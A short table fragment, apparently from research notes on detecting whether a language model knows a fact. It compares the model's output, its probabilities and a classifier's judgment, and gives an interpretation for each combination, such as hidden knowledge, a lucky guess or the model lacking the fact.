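| Leaves it out | No preference | Favours the true statement | The model may have hidden knowledge. Asking in other contexts, or letting it reason first, may bring the fact out. |
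| Leaves it out | Favour the true statement | No preference | Familiar wording may explain the probabilities, or the classifier may be too weak. Pairs that use the same words can help to decide. |
| Includes the fact | No preference | No preference | The text may contain a lucky guess or something that the prompt supplied. More samples and new wordings are needed. |
| Leaves it out | No preference | No preference | The model probably lacks the fact, unless the test statements use wording that is unfamiliar to it. |
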